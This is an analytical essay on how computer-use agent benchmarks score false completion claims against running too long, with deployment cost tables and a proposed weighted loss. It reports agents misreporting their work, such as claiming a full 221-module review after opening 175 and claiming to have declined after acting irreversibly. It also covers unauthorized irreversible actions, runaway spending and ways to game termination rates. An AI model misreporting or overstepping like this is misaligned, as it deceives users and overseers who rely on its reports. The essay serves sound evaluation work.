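OSWorld 2.0's published scores don't include how runs end. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a summary of the benchmark, the leaderboard reports the share of tasks completed in full and a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed. The benchmark would be well suited to measuring both errors, because its 108 tasks take agents more than 300 steps on average and give them many chances to stop too soon or get stuck.

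Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an account of a talk by Mengqi Yuan, who helped build the benchmark, lists submitting unfinished tasks as complete among agents' common failures but gives no count. Yuan also explained that the benchmark, like the original OSWorld, scores only the final state of the machine.

Long tasks also make it harder to say what a false completion is. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. The tasks it did not complete must therefore have earned an average of:

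(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

If it had claimed completion on all of these, 79% of its runs would have ended in a false claim, but on average it would have done more than two fifths of the work. A benchmark that counts every such claim as equally false would not distinguish an agent that missed one of about 27 checkpoints from one that did nothing. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had completed more than 45% of the tasks, so the highest possible rate of false claims had fallen below 55%.

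### Which comparisons hold

The safest comparisons are within one study, where the agents attempted the same tasks under the same limit. In such comparisons, M3A claimed completion more readily than SeeAct, and Kumar and colleagues' pipeline made fewer false claims per run than UI-TARS-1.5-7B but more per failure. These results still reflect each agent's software and prompts as well as its model.

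Comparisons among the desktop rows with 100 steps are reasonable when the differences are large. The gap between OpenCUA-7B's 67% of runs and the 18% for Kumar and colleagues' agent is far too wide to come from checker errors. The gap between that 18% and VLAA-GUI's 25% with Sonnet is harder to interpret, because a step means different things in the two systems. Kumar and colleagues count only mouse and keyboard actions as steps, not file reads or shell commands, and they also used clarified instructions for 13 of the 361 tasks.

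Results with different step budgets are not comparable, even for the same model. Without the completion check, Gemini 3 Flash made false claims in 17% of runs with a 15-step budget and in 28% with a 100-step budget. That difference is larger than the one between Flash and Sonnet in the table.

The July audit labels each failed run by its earliest decisive error, not by how it ended, so its figures cannot be compared directly with the 90% of failures that ended in a false claim in Kumar and colleagues' study. In the audit, an agent that clicks the same button 27 times and then claims success counts as a case of repetition. Of the 122 genuine failures, 36 began with repeating an action that had no effect and 20 with a planning loop, which together make up 46%. Only eight (7%) began with a premature stop. The two studies also covered different agents, and the two models that labelled the audit's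 runs agreed only moderately on the causes.

The phone and desktop results for UI-TARS-1.5 are roughly comparable if the phone study used a version similar to the 7B model in the desktop study. When it failed a task, it claimed completion 47% of the time on phones and 48% on desktops. The share of its completion claims that were false differed more, at 22% on phones and 55% on desktops, mainly because it completed about 63% of the phone tasks and only 31% of the desktop ones. The similarity between the 47% and 48% figures could be a coincidence.

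### Web against desktop

The table does not support a general difference between web and desktop agents. Neither web row gives a rate of false completions, and the desktop rows alone range from 18% to 67% of runs. The web studies mostly counted patterns of behaviour and the desktop studies mostly counted how runs ended, which may be why web agents appear to loop and desktop agents appear to claim success too soon. The July audit includes 93 web failures and 57 desktop ones, but it pools their causes, and the web and desktop runs came from different collections.

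A fairer test would give one agent both kinds of task with the same software and budget. Kumar and colleagues' results come close, since 46 of their 361 tasks were in the Chrome browser. The agent failed nine of those (19.6%) and 62 of the other 315 (19.7%). Kumar and colleagues don't report how all nine browser failures ended, but false completions make up at most 19.6% of the browser runs and between 17.5% and 19.7% of the others. These figures don't suggest that the agent made false claims more often in the browser, although nine failures are too few to rule out a moderate difference either way.

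The number of applications mattered more. The agent made false claims in 27 of the 93 tasks that involved several applications (29%), compared with 37 of the 268 other tasks (14%).

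## Which error costs more in which deployment

How serious a stopping error is depends on whether anyone checks the result, how soon an unfinished task does harm, whether the user can reverse further actions, and how much each step costs. If an agent falsely reports that it has changed the delivery address, the user can lose a parcel, but a false report that it has compared ten hotels may do no harm, since the user might have been happy with the first one.

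Checking matters most when an agent wrongly reports that it has finished. If the agent says it updated an address, and the user opens the address book and sees the old one, the user loses a few seconds and the agent has to try again. But a success message gives the user a reason not to look. Some results are also much harder to check. Finding out whether an agent read 200 files properly takes nearly as long as reading them.

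The harm from either error depends partly on how soon the task must be done. If an agent stops before saving a new address, the mistake does no harm until the next order, so the user may have weeks to notice. But if an agent spends the day an insurance policy lapses retrying a payment form that will never work, the user may learn of the problem too late to pay the premium another way.

Extra actions are mostly harmless when they are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. For example, saving the same address a second time changes nothing, but clicking "Buy" a second time creates a second order.

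Steps themselves are usually cheap. Kumar and colleagues' OSWorld agent spent a little over one cent a step on the infeasible tasks it failed to refuse, so 100 wasted steps would cost little more than a dollar. A step can cost far more if it calls a paid service or rents computers.

| Deployment | How a false completion comes to light | What extra actions can do | Error that usually costs more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
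| Purchase or payment | The goods don't arrive, or a reminder does | Pay twice | Running too long, once the agent has clicked "Buy" |
| File or record change | Someone opens the file or relies on the record | Clutter a file, overwrite or duplicate a record | False completion, if the user can undo the extra changes |
| Review or audit | A missed problem causes trouble | Little, beyond the cost of more reading | False completion |
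| Read-only search | The user opens the source, or acts on a wrong answer | Little, unless each step is expensive | False completion, if the user acts on the answer |

The last column is a judgement based on these factors, not a measurement, and a deadline can reverse it.

### Purchases and payments

If an agent claims to have bought something but never clicked "Buy", the user can usually still order it. If it clicks twice, the user may pay twice and have to get the money back.

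Getting money back after an agent's financial mistake could be difficult. *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant in a transaction received, which can help in a dispute. But according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol doesn't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. A duplicate purchase might be easier to dispute, because the records could show that the user wanted only one, but that is a guess about how a shop or bank would respond.

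When goods are scarce, a false report of completion can do more harm than running too long. If an agent wrongly reports that it has bought two seats for a concert that then sells out, the user can't buy them later, whereas a user whose agent kept going and bought four may be able to sell the extra two.

An agent that buys the right item only once can still cause a duplicate order if it never reports the purchase, because the user may see that the run timed out and order again by hand. SeeAct failed to report completion in more than half of its successful phone runs.

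### Files, records and users who cannot see the screen

Edits to a document rarely do immediate harm, and most programs can undo them. A few extra actions therefore tend to do less harm than a false claim that the document is ready, if the user can easily tell what happened. The eight participants in *Are We There Yet?* were all blind, so they could not easily tell what the agent had done.

Study participants used an agent called OLLA on their own computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 programs, most often Word and Excel. OLLA ran on GPT-5 during the study, and the researchers later repeated every command with four other models. Four annotators labelled each attempt as a success, a partial completion (the agent did at least one necessary step but didn't finish the task) or a failure. GPT-5 succeeded in 52.5% of attempts and partly completed another 34.3%.

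Of the five models' 2,148 partial completions, 410 (19.1%) involved a termination failure, meaning the agent stopped too early, carried on without changing anything meaningful, or repeated the same action. The reported figure isn't broken down by type, so it can't show which error was more common.

It also leaves out some errors of both kinds. Loops without any progress were counted as outright failures, so they aren't among the 2,148 partial completions. Runs in which the agent missed only the final click form a separate group with no published count. In 481 of the partial completions (22.4%), the agent lost one of the user's requirements, for example by changing the font to Arial but not the size to 14. If it then announced that it had finished, that was also a false completion. Some of these 481 may overlap with the 410 termination failures, which make up 6.5% of all 6,290 attempts.

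The Excel agent that ran too long left the user with the right sheet and some unneeded ones, while the Word agent that stopped before the final Save left the user without a PDF. The Word run belongs to the uncounted group of missed final clicks, not to the 410.

A sighted user would notice the extra sheet tabs and could quickly check the folder for the PDF. A screen reader presents the interface largely one item at a time, so a blind user has to know what to look for and navigate to it. In another task, the agent inserted a page number aligned to the right instead of centred. A sighted user would easily see the mistake on the page, but a screen-reader user might not find it without checking the footer's alignment.

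OLLA gives audio feedback after every action and when the model marks the task complete. When the agent keeps going, the user can hear that it hasn't finished. After a false completion, the user hears that the task is done, and that message comes from the same model that made the mistake. To check, the user has to do some of the navigation that the agent was supposed to save, so a false completion is likely to be worse for a blind user than for a sighted one.

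Wrongly giving up on a task causes a similar problem. One agent reported that Word had no option for the custom margins the user wanted, although the option existed. A sighted user might spot it in the menu, but someone who depends on the agent's description could reasonably conclude that Word can't set custom margins.

Unwanted changes are also hard to notice without sight. If the agent had overwritten a paragraph instead of adding sheets, a blind user might not have discovered it until much later. Both errors are therefore more harmful when the user has difficulty inspecting the screen, but a false completion also includes a report that the task succeeded.

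The researchers didn't measure these costs, and they don't report how often participants believed a false claim or how long they took to discover that it was false. Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying whole types of task after repeated failures. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." The failure rates therefore cover only tasks that people were willing to hand over, and don't include the cost of useful work that people never delegated.

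Mistakes in shared records leave less time for correction than mistakes in a private document. An agent saved the wrong insurance number in LegacyWorld, but this did no harm because the error happened in a test. In a real clinic, someone could bill the wrong insurer before anyone checked. Accidentally creating a duplicate patient record is also dangerous, because staff may update one copy and read the other.

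### Reviews and audits

People often delegate a review to avoid reading the material themselves, so nobody may notice a gap until a missed problem causes trouble. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with a test called OverclaimBench. The test covers coding agents, which read files and type commands, so its rates may not apply to agents that operate a graphical interface.

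Twelve models reviewed collections of 100 to 519 files in five scenarios, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each collection fit within the models' context windows, and every run ended on its own. An agent that left files unread could have kept reading, so it had stopped too early in the strict sense.

In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. The agent's report was misleading in 622 of those runs (80.4%). In 409 of the 622, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in the other 213 it didn't mention the unread files.

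In one run, Claude Opus 5 checked payments software before release and reported that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". It had opened 175. One of the 46 unopened modules contained the defect it missed, a running balance that treated incoming and outgoing money the same way.

Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four such defects in each collection. The table shows how many the agents missed.

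| What the agent read and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't, so the unread files, rather than the claim itself, explain much of the difference. The mix of scenarios probably also contributes.

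The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs involved the mathematical proofs, where defects were harder to spot. A score based only on defects found would rank these honest agents last, even though their users knew that someone still had to check for defects. Agents missed a planted defect 1,702 times and warned in the report that the review was incomplete in only 367 of those cases (22%).

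Continuing is also more useful here than in most deployments. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to share the reading with helper agents or prohibited it from doing so. Agents reported 69.6% of the defects with helpers and 49.9% without. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 runs with helpers because far fewer reviews were incomplete, although the share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

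A model that reads more can still miss errors. Even when Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with a faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof.

These rates aren't necessarily typical of all reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

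### Searches that change nothing

An agent that only reads pages can't place an order or overwrite a record, so extra steps usually just take time and add to model fees. If it stops too early and gives a wrong answer, the harm depends on what the user does with that answer. The wrong opening hours waste a trip, but a wrong answer about whether a medicine has been recalled could injure someone. Neither error does much harm if the user checks the source before acting.

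Reading can still be expensive when the agent can rent computers. According to InfoQ (2026), someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account in May 2026 and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. Such a scan only finds out which services respond. The network engineer Lan Tian (2026) reported in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

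Parts of this story are uncertain. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026) notes that Lan Tian later conceded "bankrupted" was an exaggeration, that some readers suspect an impostor wrote the operator's later messages, and that the dollar figure comes from the agent's own statements.

### Runaway bills and unrequested purchases

An agent that got stuck ran up a much larger bill, about $50,000. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, summarizes the case on a company blog and credits it to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security business. Pogorelec (2026) also covered it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. A financial-services company had deployed the agent to resolve anomalies in the company's accounts. When the agent encountered a corrupted value, its formatting tool failed, and it kept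 trying to force a correction. It made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour and disrupted live transactions.

This is futile continuation at about $3.30 a call, nearly 300 times the cost of a step in the OSWorld example. If every call cost the same, a limit of 100 calls would have capped the bill at about $330. A billing alert would probably have come too late, because InfoQ reports that cloud alerts lag spending by about a day.

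Smaller sums can also go unnoticed for a while. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of Maxio, was out at dinner when he caught his agent wasting $1,000 on model usage. Jenkins called the waste "pretty annoying" for one weekend.

The accounting agent kept running without finishing its task, and the DN42 agent seems to have done the same. Recognizing success better would not have helped them. They needed a spending limit or the ability to recognize that the work was going badly.

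Acting outside the request is a different problem from stopping too early or running too long. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs that weren't on his shopping list. The agent had put four cartons in the cart, and Smith didn't notice them when he approved the order at checkout. Adding the eggs was a mistake in itself, so stopping promptly at the end of the list would not necessarily have prevented it.

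In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study more serious departures from the request. In their main example, the user wants an account with restricted access, and the agent changes the login settings for the whole system, making it easier to attack. They distinguish this from a slip, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save. They got Claude Haiku 4.5 to behave harmfully in up to 72.5% of the operating-system scenarios they tried by repeatedly rewording harmless instructions to make harm more likely, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use.

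Sahu and Pandey saw an agent place a duplicate order on their copy of Fiverr. This is a clearer case of acting after completion, although nobody lost money on the test site. On a real site, a buyer might blame the shop for the duplicate, which could make the agent's error hard to recognize from complaints.

### When one extra click is the worse error

There is a good case that false completion is the worse error in general. Unlike a visible failure, it gives the user no warning, and it is how strong desktop agents on OSWorld usually fail. It can also lead the user to do something irreversible. For example, someone who is told that a backup has finished may wipe the old computer and lose the files, even though every action the agent took was harmless.

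For some tasks, one extra click is clearly worse than stopping too early. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the oldest backup on a disk. If the agent claims success without deleting anything, the disk is a little fuller than the user thinks. If it deletes the backup but doesn't detect that the task is done, it may look at the list again, find that another backup is now the oldest, and delete that one too, although the user wanted to keep it. Repeating a bank transfer carries a similar risk, because the sender may not be able to get the extra money back.

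With a job application due at midnight, by contrast, a duplicate may be impossible to withdraw but is only mildly embarrassing, while a false claim that the application went in could make the applicant miss out on the job. Which error is worse therefore depends both on whether the click can be undone and on whether the user could recover if it never happened.

An agent that can't tell whether its click worked can often check a list of sent payments or submitted applications before doing anything else. If there is no list, it can stop and report that it doesn't know. That report helps only if someone reads it in time, so before leaving an agent to work alone, the user should tell it whether a missing action or a duplicate would be worse.

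## Scoring the two errors with different weights

An agent that has just clicked Save has to decide whether to claim completion or do something more. The better choice depends on how likely it is that the task is done and on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the task is done, F the cost of a false completion, and O the cost of acting again on a finished task. If correct choices cost nothing, the expected costs are:

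claiming completion = (1 − p)F

acting again = pO

The agent should claim completion when that is the cheaper option, which means when

p > F / (F + O)

| F : O | Claim completion when p exceeds | A task where these costs might apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 : 1 | 0.91 | Backing up a computer that the user is about to wipe |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | Collecting prices for a casual comparison |
| 1 : 10 | 0.09 | Deleting the oldest backup on a disk |

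Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so neither has to be estimated on its own. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this rule and points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The last row still looks odd. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it has deleted the backup, the rule makes it claim success. That is better than risking a second deletion, but the user gets a message that is probably false. This happens because the rule compares only two options and doesn't let the agent admit uncertainty.

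The rule also assumes that continuing an undone task is free. In practice it uses up steps, and the agent may never finish. If continuing an undone task costs G, the threshold becomes

p > (F − G) / (F − G + O)

With F = 10 and O = 1, a G of 2 lowers the threshold only from 0.91 to 0.89, but a G of 9 lowers it to 0.50. If G is larger than F, the formula implies that the agent should falsely claim success even when it knows the task is unfinished. Honestly reporting failure would then be better than either option.

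Counting a loss on one side only is an easy mistake. If F includes the harm of a parcel going to the old address, G must include that harm too, multiplied by the chance that the agent never saves the new address. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a published cost table for loan decisions. The table listed a cost to the bank for rejecting a good customer but none for rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

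None of this helps if the agent's estimate of p is poor. Kumar and colleagues found that the probabilities their model assigned to its own words did not predict which OSWorld runs would fail.

### Checking or asking first

Often the agent can find out whether the task is done before it commits to either option. Suppose a read-only check costs K and always gives the right answer. It is cheaper than claiming completion when K < (1 − p)F, and cheaper than acting again when K < pO, so the agent should check when

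K/O < p < 1 − K/F

With F = 1, O = 10 and K = 0.1, the agent should check for every p from 0.01 to 0.90. An agent that is 10% sure it deleted the backup should therefore look at the list of backups.

A check can be worthwhile even if it is sometimes wrong. With F = 10, O = 1 and p = 0.8, the expected loss is 2 for claiming completion, 0.8 for acting again and 0.1 for a perfect check. If the check wrongly passes one undone task in five, its expected loss rises to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.5, which is still the lowest of the three.

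But a check has to provide new evidence, and a second look at the same screenshot may not. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), the model that judges completion can read files, list folders and query application databases on the live machine, but can't change anything. This lets it catch a spreadsheet formula the agent typed but never saved, or a browser bookmark that didn't persist, both of which can look correct on screen.

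The same calculation applies to asking the user, which usually carries a larger penalty than a check. Either can be worthwhile only if its penalty is less than FO/(F + O). With F = 10 and O = 1, that limit is 0.91, so an interruption with a penalty of 1 is never worthwhile. With F = O = 10, the limit is 5. Asking is therefore most useful when both mistakes are serious, as with a payment that is due today and that the agent can't safely repeat. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) recommend a single bounded check, followed by a handover to a person if the check is inconclusive, which also prevents the agent from checking forever.

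*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared such options at 1,036 decision points in a simulated tool-using environment. At each point, the researchers tried every permitted kind of action: asking the user, searching without changing anything, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. They then let the agent finish and scored the result for success, with penalties for interaction and for any unauthorized irreversible action. Always asking scored 0.165 below the best fixed choice and always committing to an irreversible action scored 0.210 below it, while always searching scored only 0.007 below. A read-only search was therefore a good default in that environment. A trained controller that chose an action for each situation scored only 0.009 above the best fixed choice, a gain that could be due to chance.

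### A weighted loss for the phone agents

Weights can also be applied to whole runs after the fact. Suppose a run costs 0 if the agent completes the task and says so, 1 if it is overdue or fails visibly, and k if it ends in a false completion. Then

loss = k × false claims + runs without a claim

Chen and colleagues did not score their agents this way. The ranking below is a new calculation from SPA-Bench's counts, with illustrative weights. "No agent" means the user does all 150 tasks by hand, with a penalty of 1 for each.

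| Option | Loss | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 9 | k = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M3A | 31k + 23 | **54** | 116 | 178 | 302 | 395 |
| MobileAgent | 6k + 95 | 101 | **113** | **125** | 149 | 167 |
| SeeAct | 3k + 120 | 123 | 129 | 135 | **147** | 156 |
| No agent | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | **150** |

M3A is the best choice when k is below about 2.9, MobileAgent from there to about 8.3, and SeeAct from there to 10. Above 10, the user is better off without any of them. The other four GPT-4o agents are never the best choice.

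An agent is better than no agent only while k is below 1 divided by its premature rate. For M3A, with 31 false claims out of 127, that limit is about 4.1. This is the lowest limit of the three agents, so M3A, which has by far the highest success rate, is the first to become worse than no agent as k rises.

SeeAct's place in this ranking is much less secure than M3A's lead at k = 1 because it depends on a count of only three false claims. If four of its 30 claims were false, its loss would be 4k + 120, and it would not be the best choice at any k. A single mistake by SPA-Bench's success detector could account for the extra false claim. The 95% confidence interval for SeeAct's premature rate is about 2% to 27%, so the value of k at which it stops being useful could be anywhere from just under 4 to nearly 50.

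The weight given to an overdue run matters too. If it is 0 instead of 1, because the user finds the task done and doesn't mind the missing report, SeeAct's loss falls to 3k + 88 and MobileAgent's to 6k + 86. M3A is then best up to a k of about 2.3, SeeAct is best from there to about 20.7, and MobileAgent is never best. Whether MobileAgent or SeeAct is the better cautious agent depends mostly on how much the user minds not hearing about finished work.

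Under the same loss, VLAA-GUI's completion check can be worth having even though it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate at 50 steps in one of the desktop experiments. By the earlier rough reconstruction, the check removed 25 false claims and added about 47 runs without a claim. It therefore lowers the loss when 25k > 47, which means a false completion must be at least about twice as bad as a visible failure.

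On 361 tasks, Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent made 64 false claims and ended ten other tasks with neither a claim nor a correct refusal. If a false claim has weight k and each of the ten other failures has weight 1, the agent's loss is 64k + 10. Even this strong agent is no better than no agent once k reaches about 5.5.

### Scores that already work this way

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived a similar rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something, an approach now called selective prediction. In the version that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes, the loss is 1 for an error and c for declining, so the system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. Dividing the agent's loss above by k gives the same rule with c = 1/k, so the agent should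 claim completion only when p exceeds 1 − 1/k.

This matches the earlier threshold once both use the same baseline. A run that ends with the task unfinished and no claim of completion already gets a penalty of 1, so a false claim adds only k − 1. The 10:1 ratio in the first table therefore corresponds to k = 11.

Some exams have used the same idea, deducting marks for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives several examples, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. It proposes that AI benchmarks do the same and state a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above t.

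Subtracting such a score from 1 gives the loss above, with k equal to 1 plus the penalty. We can therefore apply published penalties to the phone agents. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, deducts 1 point for a wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, deducts 4 points.

| Scoring rule | Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent k | Confidence needed | Best choice on SPA-Bench |
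| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AA-Omniscience* | 1 | 2 | 50% | M3A |
| *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, t = 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 75% | MobileAgent |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 4 | 5 | 80% | MobileAgent |
| *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, t = 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 90% | SeeAct, tied with no agent |

(The paper itself gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

The comparison with question answering is limited because declining to answer a question changes nothing, while an agent that doesn't claim completion may keep clicking and undo its work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian make a similar point about selective prediction, which was designed for single answers and doesn't account for actions the agent has already taken.

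A score for detecting depression from social media posts does put a price on delay. It is called ERDE, and *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives its definition. Missing a depressed person costs 1, a false alarm costs about 0.13, and a correct alarm after k posts costs

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

where k is now the number of posts and o is a deadline. With a deadline of 50, an alarm after 45 posts costs less than 0.01, one after 50 costs 0.5, and one after 55 costs more than 0.99. A computer-use benchmark could charge for late completion claims in this way, which SPA-Bench treats as correct stops, although a gentler curve would suit tasks without a sharp deadline.

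ERDE also shows that a weight can look more objective than it is. Its false-alarm weight of 0.13 is the share of depressed people in the original test set (52 of 401), not a measure of the harm a false alarm does. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) shows that a competition was still using nearly the same figure this year.

### Who chooses k

The most obvious objection to a weighted score is that any value of k is partly a matter of opinion. But an ordinary success rate also has weights. It scores a false completion and a visible failure equally, at 0, so an agent can't raise its score by admitting that it failed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an extreme case in which graders of web agents gave zero to both an agent that declined to act and one that leaked the user's credit card details.

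Users may find it easier to choose a threshold than a penalty. Doctors use this approach in decision curve analysis, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains using the example of a prostate biopsy. A man who would have the biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a user who wants an agent to be at least 80% sure before it reports success is implicitly setting k to 5.

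The analysis then plots the benefit over a range of thresholds. For completion claims, with n runs, it would be:

net benefit = true claims/n − (k − 1) × false claims/n

This equals 1 − loss/n, so it gives the same ranking as the table above. Readers can find their own k on the curve instead of accepting the benchmark's. The range should still be fixed in advance, since a developer could otherwise show only the part where their agent wins. For example, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 for a cancer test but limits interpretation in advance to those up to 0.30, where a missed cancer counts between about 2.3 and 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral.

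A single k for a whole benchmark may also be too crude. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. A benchmark could likewise set a higher k for sending a tax return than for changing the wallpaper.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes another option, telling the model the threshold. Even an arbitrary threshold is then fair, because every model can adapt to it. SPA-Bench's agents weren't told a threshold, so the ranking above reflects their default behaviour and doesn't show how well they could follow a stated k. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that a single language model can be trained to answer or abstain according to the target in its prompt, including on competition mathematics. This is some reason to think an agent could learn to do the same for completion claims, but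 judging whether a task is complete from a partly visible desktop may be harder than judging one's own answer to a maths problem.

### Gaming the rates

An agent can get a perfect score on either of SPA-Bench's termination rates without being useful. If it claims completion only on the one task it finds easiest, its premature rate can be 0%. If it claims completion at the first step of every run, it never reaches the step limit, so it has no overdue runs. Both agents do badly on the weighted loss. The first has a loss of 149, hardly better than no agent, and the second has a loss of 150k.

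A less obvious trick is to claim completion just before the budget runs out. If SeeAct had done this in the 116 runs that reached the limit, 32 of the extra claims would have been true and 84 false. Its success rate under the stricter rule, which requires a claim, would have risen from 18.0% to 39.3%, even though it was no better at the tasks or at recognizing success. Its loss would have changed from 3k + 120 to 87k + 4, which is lower only if k is below about 1.4.

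Refusals need a separate safeguard. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one and decline the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. Agents that always act or always refuse score 0, and one that chooses at random can't expect more than 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The benchmark also checks the record of the agent's actions, because some agents did something irreversible and then said they had declined.

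The same design would work for testing whether an agent stops at the right time. A benchmark could start the agent in two nearly identical states, one with the new address saved and one with it only typed into the form, and give credit only if the agent stops in the first and continues in the second. This would detect an agent that always stops, which Sahu and Pandey's test could not do.

Publishing the scores of a few trivial agents would also help. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an audit in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, outscoring GPT-4o.

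### What a weighted score still hides

When k is 2.88, M3A and MobileAgent have the same loss, about 112, although M3A makes five times as many false claims. Like a success rate, the loss doesn't show that difference. A change can also raise the overall score while making a serious error more common. The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* raised the benchmark's overall score, but unauthorized irreversible actions became more frequent in every comparison where Liu, Jiao and colleagues report them separately.

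Reporting the components separately avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues define a utility for coding runs but report cost and success separately, so that readers can supply their own value for a solved task. *CodeActionBench* shows why even the false-claim rate can mislead about honesty when reported alone. In its robot tasks, two systems built on Anthropic's Opus models falsely claimed success in 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. The second made fewer false claims because 44% of its failed attempts ended without any claim, compared with 29% for the first. It also correctly reported failure less often, in 29.3% of failed attempts compared with 36.8%.

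### A minimal report

A weighted score should come with enough detail for a reader to recalculate it. The last column below shows what SPA-Bench reports about SeeAct.

| Item | What to report | SeeAct on SPA-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | Counts of true and false claims, right and wrong refusals, honest failure reports, finished and unfinished runs at the limit, and errors | 27 true claims, 3 false claims, 32 finished and 84 unfinished at the limit, 4 errors |
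| Claim precision | True claims divided by all claims | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| First success | The first step at which the goal was met, if any | Not reported |
| Harm after first success | Duplicates, undone work and other unwanted changes | Not reported |
| Budget | The step limit and what counts as a step | About twice the human number of steps |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals and the checker's error rate | 73% to 98% for claim precision; the detector's F1 is 0.926 |

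Knowing when the task was first complete would show whether the agent declared success late or undid finished work, but to find this, the benchmark has to check or save the state during the run.

A check of the final state can miss harm an agent does after completing the task. *AutomationBench* (2026) gives the same score to an agent that updates a sales record once and one that updates it five times, and the only recorded difference is the higher cost. This is reasonable when the repeated action is harmless, but not when it is a payment. The benchmark therefore also specifies outcomes that must not occur, such as an email going to the whole company instead of one person.

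*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades each run in more detail, once for success and once for particular kinds of failure, using the final databases, the log of calls to other software and the agent's messages. A run can pass the first grading and still have problems in the second. The second grading distinguishes a duplicate effect, where a repeated action takes effect twice, from an unverified retry, where the agent repeats an action without checking and only by luck avoids a duplicate effect.

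The budget entry should report results at more than one limit if possible, because a larger budget can turn visible failures into false claims. The uncertainty entry should cover uncertainty from the checker as well as from the number of tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewers could not settle five of the 150 audited verdicts from the published evidence. Saved screenshots and timestamped agent actions would let others recheck a disputed claim, which matters most for an agent like SeeAct, whose ranking can change with one verdict.
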